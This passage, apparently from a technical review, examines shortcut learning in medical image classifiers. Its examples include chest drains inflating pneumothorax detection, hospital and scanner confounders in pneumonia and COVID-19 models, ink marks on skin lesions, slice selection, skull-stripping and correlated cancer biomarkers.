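The original version of that source allows a fairer comparison. It has 3,064 images from only 233 patients, and Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, found no exact duplicates in it. They trained four networks on splits that kept all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, and on splits that ignored patient identity. Both kinds of split had the same number of images of each tumour type. Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher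 when patients could appear in both sets. In a further experiment, they kept the test images fixed and replaced some training images with other images of the test patients. Only one of five planned comparisons showed a significant effect, so they could not establish that the networks were recognising individual patients.

Removing duplicates leaves any shortcut in place. Nearly all the tumour-free images in the merged collection come from a single source. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model on only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, and it separated tumour from tumour-free images with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. Their best network reached 98.9%. Networks don't receive the file properties, but the pixels can carry traces of the same source. Asare found that blanking out the brain reduced accuracy to between 26% and 40%, compared with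 25% for guessing. This suggests that the classifier did not rely on the background alone, although the brain region could also contain traces of the source.

Developers should still remove duplicates and split by patient, because otherwise they cannot know what the held-out score measures. But these steps would not expose the fault in the tumour-scan example. Even if all 2,000 scans came from different people, the classifier would be 94% accurate on the held-out ones.

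## Chest drains and pneumothorax: the best-documented case

A pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse partly or completely. It can follow an injury or a medical procedure, or occur without warning when a weak spot on the lung's surface bursts. Some small ones heal without treatment, but *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* describes others that cause the lungs and circulation to fail if untreated. Doctors usually look for a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, where it appears as a dark area beyond the edge of the lung, without the fine lines that blood vessels make. The dark area can be very faint, especially if the patient was lying down.

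A common treatment is a chest drain, a flexible plastic tube that a doctor passes through the chest wall to let the air out. On the X-ray it appears as a long bright line, which people can learn to spot without medical training. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, had two data scientists label drains in 3,543 X-rays. A network trained on their labels detected drains with an AUC of about 0.90, measured against a radiologist's labels.

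As with tumour scans, archives tend to hold more images taken after treatment than before it, because doctors repeat the X-ray to check whether the lung has re-expanded and whether the tube is still in the right place.

The labels add to the problem. ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and 5,302 of the X-rays are labelled "pneumothorax". A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Cheplygina and colleagues warn that the labels may not match the images. For example, if a report mentions a pneumothorax that the drain has already cured, the program may still apply the label, even though the drain is the only related feature visible in the image.

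### The first measurement and its replications

In the error audit described earlier, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a publicly available network trained on ChestX-ray14. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its flags were correct 90% of the time in the subgroup with drains and 60% of the time in the subgroup without them, perhaps partly because there were more cases with drains.

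A radiologist on the team found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images, but this figure does not fit the AUCs well. If all three AUCs use the same pneumothorax-free images, the overall AUC must equal the average of the other two, weighted by subgroup size. That average would be 0.91 if 80% of cases were drained, but the overall AUC was 0.87, which fits a share of about 60%. Cheplygina's annotators found drains in fewer than half of the pneumothorax images they labelled, which came from other patients in the same collection. The true share is uncertain, but the gap in AUC between the two subgroups does not depend on it.

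Other groups have found the same gap. Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues, in *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, reported an AUC of 0.93 overall, 0.96 with drains and 0.89 without. Their fuller paper, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, gives lower figures, which they attribute to averaging over several training samples instead of reporting a single run. They trained networks on CheXpert images, half labelled as pneumothorax, and tested them on 300 pneumothorax images and 300 controls without a drain. The table shows the AUCs after training on 24,000 images.

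| Pneumothorax images in the test | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The gap was about twice as large at the new hospital as on CheXpert. More training data raised all the scores but reduced the gap only slightly. On CheXpert, it fell from 0.10 after training on 4,000 images to 0.08 after 24,000.

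*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also closely reproduced the original result, using drain labels from a program instead of a person. However, none of these comparisons rules out a simpler explanation. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and a large one is easier to see, so a classifier that ignored drains could still do better on patients who had them.

### Four algorithms in Munich

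*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) recorded the size of each pneumothorax, so its data can be used to check this explanation. The study used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Of these, 677 showed a pneumothorax on one side, 83 on both sides, and 2,302 were controls. Drains were present in 75% of the one-sided cases and 13% of the controls, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.9. The drain was therefore a much weaker cue than the treatment sign in the tumour-scan example, which had a ratio of 45.

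Pneumothorax size does not explain the gap between drained and undrained cases in these images. Among one-sided cases, the space between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of drained cases and 41% of undrained cases. It was over 2 cm in 28% of drained cases and 32% of undrained cases, so large, easily visible pneumothoraces were, if anything, slightly more common without a drain.

Rueckel and colleagues tested CheXNet, a well-known network trained on ChestX-ray14, and three prototypes (Algorithms 0, 1 and 2) from a team that included employees of the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers. CheXNet and Algorithm 0 had learned only from labels for whole images. For Algorithms 1 and 2, annotators had also outlined the pneumothorax in training images by tracing the edge of the collapsed lung, and these two algorithms learned to mark its location as well as give a score.

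| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training images showing pneumothorax | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Share of these with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| Training images from outside public collections | 0% | 58% |
| AUC, all one-sided cases | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUC, cases with a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUC, cases without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The controls in these three comparisons include people with and without a drain. Neither CheXNet nor Algorithm 0 scored above 0.778 overall. In an earlier study of 6,434 X-rays from the same hospital, *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues measured 0.765 for CheXNet and 0.704 for what appears to be Algorithm 0 under another name.

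The researchers then compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain with controls who had a drain, so that treating the drain as a sign of pneumothorax would give the wrong answer. Algorithm 1 could not tell these two groups apart, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. When the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and the controls did not, Algorithm 1's AUC rose as high as 0.856, and Algorithm 2's reached 0.974.

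Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) report the matching figures for CheXNet on the larger Munich set in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*. For undrained cases against drained controls, the AUC was 0.59 for the smallest pneumothoraces, 0.48 for the middle group and 0.55 for those over 2 cm. They describe all three as no better than chance, although the confidence interval for the smallest pneumothoraces (0.54 to 0.64) lies just above 0.5. For drained cases against undrained controls, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.875.

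An AUC of 0.5 in the mismatched comparison suggests that the network does respond to lesion signs, but that a drain raises the score about as much as they do. A network that detected only drains would score every drained control above every undrained patient with a pneumothorax, so its AUC would be close to 0.

Algorithm 2 depended much less on drains. Its AUC differed by 0.06 between cases with and without a drain, compared with 0.17 for Algorithm 1, and the difference was no longer statistically significant for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm. Most of the remaining bias was in the smallest pneumothoraces. Rueckel and colleagues suggest this is because many of them were too small to outline, which left few for training.

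They credit the outlines for the improvement, which is plausible because an outline marks the part of the image the label refers to. But the two algorithms were also trained on different images. More than half of Algorithm 2's training images came from clinical sites, including 3.4% from the hospital that supplied the test images, while Algorithm 1 had only public ones. None of Algorithm 2's pneumothorax images were labelled solely by a program that read reports. Algorithm 1 had outlines for nearly half of its pneumothorax images, yet it did no better overall than CheXNet, which had none. Isolating the effect of the outlines would require training the same network on the same images with and without them.

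### A classifier without the gap

A classifier need not rely on drains to detect a pneumothorax. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial classifier on 2,557 examinations from Australia and the United States. Three chest radiologists provided the correct answers, with access to each patient's earlier and later images. The AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 after the researchers removed everyone with a drain, cases and controls alike. For tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to the other side, the AUC was 0.997 overall and 0.998 after the same exclusion.

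The developers had trained this classifier to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. Seah and colleagues think that labelling drains separately kept the network from confusing them with pneumothorax. Their evidence is indirect. Of the four features they examined, only the patient's position had no label in training, and the AUC fell furthest, to 0.968, in patients who were not upright. A pneumothorax is also harder to see in those patients, so the missing label may not have caused the drop.

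The company that sells the classifier funded the study and employed most of the researchers, though not Oakden-Rayner. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain. Even so, an AUC of 0.986 among people without drains is strong evidence that the classifier recognised the pneumothorax itself. Because this subgroup excluded controls with drains, the figure does not measure how often the classifier raises a false alarm for people who have a drain for another reason.

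### The gap between men and women

Chest X-ray classifiers often do better for one sex than the other, and the difference can remain even when the training data include equal numbers of men and women. Earlier researchers looked for an anatomical cause and ruled out the shadow of breast tissue. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the gap in pneumothorax detection to chest drains.

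Researchers trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, using equal numbers of men and women and one image per patient. They used slice discovery, a method that groups similar images to find those on which a classifier does badly. The proportion of images showing a drain differed between the best and worst groups, so they compared the networks' pneumothorax scores for images with and without a drain. Scores were higher with a drain in both datasets and for both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

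Drains were also more common in men, but in different patient groups in the two collections. In ChestX-ray14, 49.5% of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In CheXpert, about half of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain regardless of sex, but among people without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A network that raises its score for a drain will therefore give high scores to a larger share of men than women without a pneumothorax in CheXpert, which will lower its AUC for men.

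On CheXpert test images with the natural mix of drains, the AUCs for men and women differed significantly (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). A developer who saw only the original gap might have tried to fix it by adding more images of the sex with the lower AUC, which would not have removed the cause.

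Drains may not account for the whole gap. A result above p = 0.1 does not prove that the sexes had equal AUCs, and the groups of images also differed in the patients' other diseases. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, the classifiers generally did better for women too, although none of the controls had a drain. The drain labels came partly from non-experts, and the annotators discarded images on which they disagreed, so faint or partly hidden drains may be missing from the comparison.

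### Pretrained vision-language models

The networks above learned from labels such as "pneumothorax". Vision-language models learn by matching X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports, and can then classify an image by comparing it with a short phrase. Training on reports doesn't remove the association between chest drains and pneumothorax, because the reports also describe patients who had already been treated.

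In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models without further training. They compared performance when every pneumothorax patient had a drain with performance when none did. Their measure combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and adjusts for how rare the disease is, so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the patients had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no gap, but this is not evidence of robustness because it was no better than guessing at finding pneumothorax in another test.

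Kina and Petersen provide a more direct comparison. Their fully trained network, described earlier, had an AUC of 0.995 when the drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 when it did not. They also trained a small classifier on top of each of two frozen medical foundation models. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.57 with MedSigLIP and from 0.90 to 0.64 with MedImageInsight. These classifiers depended less on drains than the fully trained network did, but were still clearly affected. On a balanced test set, the MedImageInsight classifier overestimated the probability of pneumothorax in patients with a drain and underestimated it in those without.

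These figures may overstate the effect of an average drain. Kina and Petersen used another network to detect the drains and kept only the images on which it was most confident, which probably favoured conspicuous tubes.

In August 2026, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues examined MedCLIP, one of the six vision-language models, in more detail in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze its image network and attached 17 small classifiers, 16 at successive depths and one at the end. They trained the classifiers on ChestX-ray14 without adding artificial marks or changing the mix of patients. On 25,596 test images, the last classifier had an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for patients with a drain and 0.812 for those without.

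The gap of 0.03 that Pedersen and colleagues found is smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but it does not show that MedCLIP ignores drains. Pedersen and colleagues compared drained cases only with drained controls, and undrained cases only with undrained controls, so scoring drained patients higher could not affect the ranking in either comparison. The mismatched comparison, on which CheXNet failed in Munich, would be a better test of whether MedCLIP relies on drains.

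Their drain labels are also doubtful. According to these labels, 63% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, but so did 46% of the controls. The second figure is hard to believe, since only 13% of the controls in Munich had a drain, even though many of them were seriously ill. Another network had produced the labels for the controls. When the researchers checked five images themselves, they found drains in three that it had labelled "no drain". Such errors mix the two groups and tend to hide a real difference between them.

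Pedersen and colleagues used the classifiers at different depths to find where in the network a shortcut arises. In earlier experiments, small, local artificial marks raised a network's confidence in its later layers, while noise across the whole image raised it in earlier layers. They measured confidence as the distance of a score from 0.5. It stayed low through the first 13 levels, then rose sharply for patients with a pneumothorax. They interpret this pattern as consistent with a shortcut based on drains.

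But confidence rose at the same depth in pneumothorax patients without a drain, so this may be where the network detects a pneumothorax. Confidence was also higher for controls with a drain than for those without, but it was measured as distance from 0.5, which does not show whether their scores were high or low. The study therefore gives weaker evidence of reliance on drains than the comparisons by Sourget and colleagues or by Kina and Petersen.

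### Is a drain valid evidence?

One can object that a classifier's use of drains is not a fault, because a drain is real evidence of a pneumothorax. In the Munich images, drains were nearly six times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in controls, and a radiologist who sees a drain will also consider the diagnosis. If the task were to find all the X-rays in an archive labelled "pneumothorax", a program that ignored drains would lose useful information.

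The objection fails for a classifier meant to alert doctors, because by the time a patient has a drain, someone has usually already found the pneumothorax. Untreated patients are the ones who need the alert, and the classifier counts their lack of a drain as evidence against the disease.

The Munich figures show how much harm this could do. A drain was absent in 25% of the one-sided cases and 87% of the controls, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.29. Suppose the lung's appearance alone suggests a 30% chance of pneumothorax. A classifier that has learned this ratio, and treats the drain as independent of the lesion signs, would lower that estimate to 11%. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the estimate should stay at 30% because the absence of a drain is uninformative.

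Rudolph and colleagues tested CheXNet on nearly this group of patients. They used 563 upright X-rays from a Munich emergency unit, none of which showed tubes or other foreign material. CheXNet's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with 0.89 in the original CheXNet paper. People could see the pneumothoraces on the same images. Trainee radiologists, working together, reached an AUC of 0.96, and trainee doctors from other specialties reached 0.84.

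A change of hospital could also lower the AUC, but CheXNet did not get worse at everything. Its AUC for fluid around the lungs rose from 0.86 in the original publication to 0.90 in the emergency unit, and for small nodules it was about 0.78 in both. For larger masses, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The drop for pneumothorax was the largest reported for this group. We would expect this if CheXNet had depended on drains, but the comparison cannot prove that it did.

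Lowering the threshold for people without drains would help little. Nobody in the emergency images had a drain, so 0.72 already measures how well CheXNet ranks such patients, and a lower threshold would find more of the pneumothoraces only by also producing many false alarms.

The errors also affect the patients most at risk. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. At the Munich hospital, radiologists took an hour and a half on average to report an X-ray with a pneumothorax, although reading one takes a minute or two. A classifier could shorten the wait by moving urgent images to the front of the queue, but one that relied on drains would move treated patients ahead of some untreated ones.

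The drain also doesn't help doctors judge whether air remains around the lung after treatment, since all of those patients have one. Doctors use drains to remove fluid too, so some people with a drain never had a pneumothorax. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists chest tubes as a common source of false alarms in this kind of software.

Whether a drain counts as valid evidence therefore depends on what the classifier is for, and clinicians can specify that before training. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians' requests sharply reduced a pneumothorax classifier's reliance on drains. The classifier's purpose also matters when choosing test images. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* compared X-rays with CT scans taken shortly before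 or after, and left out 22 of 136 affected lungs because doctors had inserted a drain between the two examinations. Keeping them would have added images in which the drain was visible but the air might already have gone.

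## Other confounders in clinical image datasets

Chest drains become linked to pneumothorax because doctors use them to treat it. In other documented cases, the misleading cue came from the hospital, something a clinician did before the diagnosis, the patient's background, the software that prepared the image, or another feature of the same disease. The source of a cue largely determines whether testing at a different hospital will expose it.

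### Hospitals and scanners

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital also works at others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, all with the same design as CheXNet. The table shows the networks' AUCs on test images.

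| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

At each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images. It scored far higher than the other two on the pooled images, mostly because it could distinguish the hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Pooling inflated the scores of the mammography networks described earlier in the same way.

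Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set so that the network found at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The specificity of the network trained on both hospitals was 71% on the pooled images, but 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH and in Indiana. A hospital that expected the network to flag about three in ten patients without pneumonia could find that it flagged nearly eight in ten.

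The network trained on pooled data had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana (0.815). The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) and the three networks may have been equally good there.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In each collection, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the two hospitals varied.

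| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more unevenly the cases were divided, the better the network did on the two hospitals it had trained on. In the most uneven collections, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. The network's AUC in Indiana seems to have fallen as the imbalance grew, but this is less certain because the confidence intervals for its highest and lowest results there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

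A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from misidentified only 12 of 22,062 NIH test images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal marker that staff place in the corner of the picture to show left or right. Removing the marker would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

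Training a classifier for use at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network, trained on Mount Sinai X-rays taken with portable machines, correctly classified all 6,254 test images as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

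Some of the difference in prevalence between hospitals came from labelling. At Mount Sinai, a program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources used stricter rules. Most of the Mount Sinai images also came from inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department. A network that recognised the hospital was therefore also detecting differences in how ill the patients were and how their images were labelled.

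The COVID-19 classifiers of 2020 had a more extreme version of this problem. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many developers took them from one source and X-rays of people without the disease from another. Any systematic difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this approach. Their first collection combined 112,120 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic with 408 from an online repository of COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers. Their second was meant to reduce the differences between sources, since all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 96,270 X-rays from one hospital with 1,596 of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals.

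Networks trained on either collection reached AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other collection, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one network and 0.70 for the other. The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%.

Taking all the images from one region did not remove the cues. In the Valencia collection, 58% of the COVID-19 X-rays and 5% of the others were front-to-back views, which hospitals use mostly for sicker patients, so the view had a likelihood ratio of about 12 for COVID-19. In the first collection, the view was less common in the COVID-19 source (26%) than in the NIH images (40%), so a network that had learned the Valencia association would tend to make errors there.

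The researchers considered other explanations for the gap between held-out and external results. Simpler models had the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain it.

They then edited individual images to test specific cues. In one test, they swapped the markers that show left and right between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In the positive image, it fell only from over 99.99% to 98.8%, so other features were enough to keep it high. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. Each edit had a larger effect than at least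 99% of 1,000 random edits of the same size, but results from individual images do not measure the average effect.

Some of the remaining performance at new hospitals probably comes from detecting lung disease, but some may come from shortcuts that work in both collections. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray also worked at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues infer from several experiments that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, though they did not measure the share directly.

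*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for differences in image sharpness and contrast in COVID-19 collections, using networks designed to detect them. It found both in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from the Valencia project that supplied DeGrave's COVID-19 images. This is compatible with DeGrave's results, because the networks could not detect other cues, such as the direction of the X-ray.

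These classifiers probably did not harm many patients. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave says that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

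### Ink marks and chosen slices

Dermatologists often draw on the skin with violet ink around a mole they plan to remove. Like a chest drain, the ink is a sign that a doctor has already noticed something. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) measured the ink's effect on a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions without ink and then with it, and also cropped the images to remove the ink.

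| Images | Melanomas found | False alarms | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of marked and unmarked patients, because the lesions were the same in every set. The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, probably because every lesion in the marked set had ink, and raising all the scores by a similar amount hardly changes their ranking. The AUC could fall more on a test set in which only some of the moles had ink.

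The study did not examine the training images, so its explanation that melanomas had ink more often than harmless moles is plausible but unconfirmed. Cropped images also gave better results than uncropped images of unmarked skin, so ink was not the only factor outside the lesion. Other features of the surrounding skin may have raised the scores, or the classifier may work better when the lesion fills more of the picture.

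In this study the harm was in false alarms. The classifier still found nearly all the melanomas that had no ink on them, unlike a pneumothorax classifier that misses patients who have no drain, although 23 melanomas are too few to rule out a smaller loss of sensitivity. In a clinic, where doctors mark the moles that worry them, a high score could also partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion yet look like independent confirmation.

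A clinician can affect a dataset without marking the images, by choosing which ones to include. An MRI scan of the head consists of many slices, but some public collections contain only a few from each patient, chosen because they show the tumour well. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified tumours with high accuracy from images that gave no information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to the choice of slices, and report that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned it.

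A pituitary tumour grows at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one will also show other structures at that level. Tumours that grow elsewhere call for different slices. A classifier could therefore learn where in the head each type of tumour usually appears without learning what any of them looks like.

Location is useful evidence, and radiologists use it too, but they have to find the tumour first. In this dataset, someone had already found it, and the choice of slice indicated its location. A program given a whole scan would not have that information. A program that relied on location would also be of little use in unusual cases, such as a tumour in a place where another type is more common. Testing on an external dataset would not reveal the fault if radiologists had chosen its slices in the same way.

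### Patient traits and image processing

A network can also predict something that the image could not plausibly show. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays from a large US arthritis study to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) cites the bean result as a warning about chance associations and notes that the network also produced spurious attribution maps.

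Hill and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted what patients drink from X-rays of their knees. Nothing in a knee shows this directly, but diet varies with sex, ethnicity and region, and a knee X-ray contains traces of the patient's sex, the clinic and the machine. The researchers linked the predictions to several such variables. Removing one cue did not solve the problem, because the network learned to use another that it had previously ignored.

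The associations with beer may well be real in the population studied, so the predictions would not necessarily fail on new patients from the same clinics. But a researcher might mistake the associations for evidence of a biological connection. An AUC of 0.73 is not obviously suspicious, since it is close to the 0.725 and 0.750 that Zech's NIH network achieved for pneumonia, which does appear on X-rays. A moderate AUC on held-out images is therefore weak evidence that an image contains signs of the thing being predicted.

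Software that prepares images can also create cues. Before training a classifier on brain MRI scans, developers often use a program to remove the skull and other surrounding tissue, a step called skull-stripping. This leaves the brain with a sharp edge against a black background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects what a network learns, using 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, matched by age and sex.

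They trained the same small network on scans with and without the skull, and on pure black-and-white versions in which every point brighter than a chosen threshold became white. This removes the differences in brightness between types of brain tissue. A low threshold leaves little more than a silhouette. Higher thresholds also show the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the highest also shows the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The table shows the mean accuracy over repeated training runs.

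| Version of the scan | With the skull | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull from the scans raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The network then did nearly as well with a silhouette of the brain as with the full image. Attribution maps also showed that networks trained on skull-stripped scans relied mainly on the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping made the network rely more on the brain's outline and less on changes in the tissue.

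It is debatable whether this is a shortcut in the sense used here. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its size and shape are real lesion signs, and skull-stripping may simply make them easier to measure. The association should also hold at other hospitals. But brains also shrink with age and in other kinds of dementia. A classifier that mostly measures shrinkage could separate patients from healthy volunteers well, as in this study, but be little help to a doctor who needs to know which disease a patient has. The outline also depends on the stripping program, so a different program or a mistake in removing the skull could change the score.

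The evidence that tissue brightness added little is also limited. Most comparisons between the black-and-white and original stripped scans showed no significant difference after correction for multiple testing, but each test set had scans from only about 50 people, too few to detect a small benefit reliably. The researchers also kept the network small to prevent overfitting, and a larger one might make more use of the tissue.

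*An unexpected confounder* (2024) found that networks also use brain shape when they classify scans from different databases, even when shape is clinically irrelevant to the task. It proposed warping every brain so that the outlines match, which removed the effect in its experiments. Tinauer and colleagues had already warped each brain to a standard template, and their networks still relied on the outline. The tasks differed, and the precision of the warping may have differed too, but the contrast suggests that developers need to check whether such a correction works on each dataset.

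### Correlated features of a cancer

All the cues above are either unrelated to the biology of the disease or only an indirect sign of it. A cue can also be a real feature of the tumour that happens to occur with the one the classifier is supposed to detect. Pathologists examine thin slices of tumour under a microscope, and laboratories run separate molecular tests for biomarkers, such as mutations that determine which drugs might work. Developers have trained networks to predict these biomarkers from images of the tissue, which would be quicker and cheaper than the molecular tests.

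In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined networks that predict biomarkers from tissue images, across several cancers, datasets and types of model. According to CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, the analysis covered more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, bowel, lung and womb cancer. The biomarkers in these datasets are strongly associated with each other and with features such as tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look. A network trained to predict one biomarker therefore learns a mixture of their signals.

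In bowel cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene are more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair that often changes how the tissue looks. Suppose 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 75 of these have a BRAF mutation, compared with 51 of the other 850. A network that recognised only MSI would predict BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.75, but within either group it would do no better than guessing. If it flagged every tumour with MSI, half of its flags would be wrong and it would miss 51 of the 126 tumours with a BRAF mutation.

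In their main test, Dawood and colleagues divided patients by the status of their other biomarkers and by their clinical features. Accuracy for one biomarker varied substantially between these groups. An overall AUC can therefore be a poor guide for patients whose biomarkers do not follow the usual pattern. A separate molecular test is most informative for these patients, because a doctor could not have guessed their result from the rest of the report.

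Dawood and colleagues also compared the networks with what a pathologist can already infer from routine features such as grade, and for several biomarkers the networks were only modestly better. In The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts*, Fayyaz Minhas, one of the researchers, compares this to judging a restaurant by the length of its queue. The comparison with grade is also a useful minimum standard, because grade is already in the pathology report and a network that barely improves on it adds little, whatever its AUC.

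As with treatment signs, testing at another hospital would often miss this problem, because the association between MSI and BRAF mutations comes from the biology of bowel cancer. Unlike a network that relies on a scanner or a text marker, one that relies on this association is using real information about the tumour, so the researchers think these tools could help decide which patients to test first, though they consider them unsuitable as a replacement for molecular testing. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning* gives similar advice to clinicians.

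### Large pretrained models

Foundation models may still depend on the peculiarities of a dataset, even though they learn from far more images than the networks in most of these studies, and usually without diagnostic labels. Their features can reveal the scanner, as described earlier, and a developer who adapts such a model using biased labels may train it to use that information. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in a pretrained model can also spread to every task for which someone adapts it.

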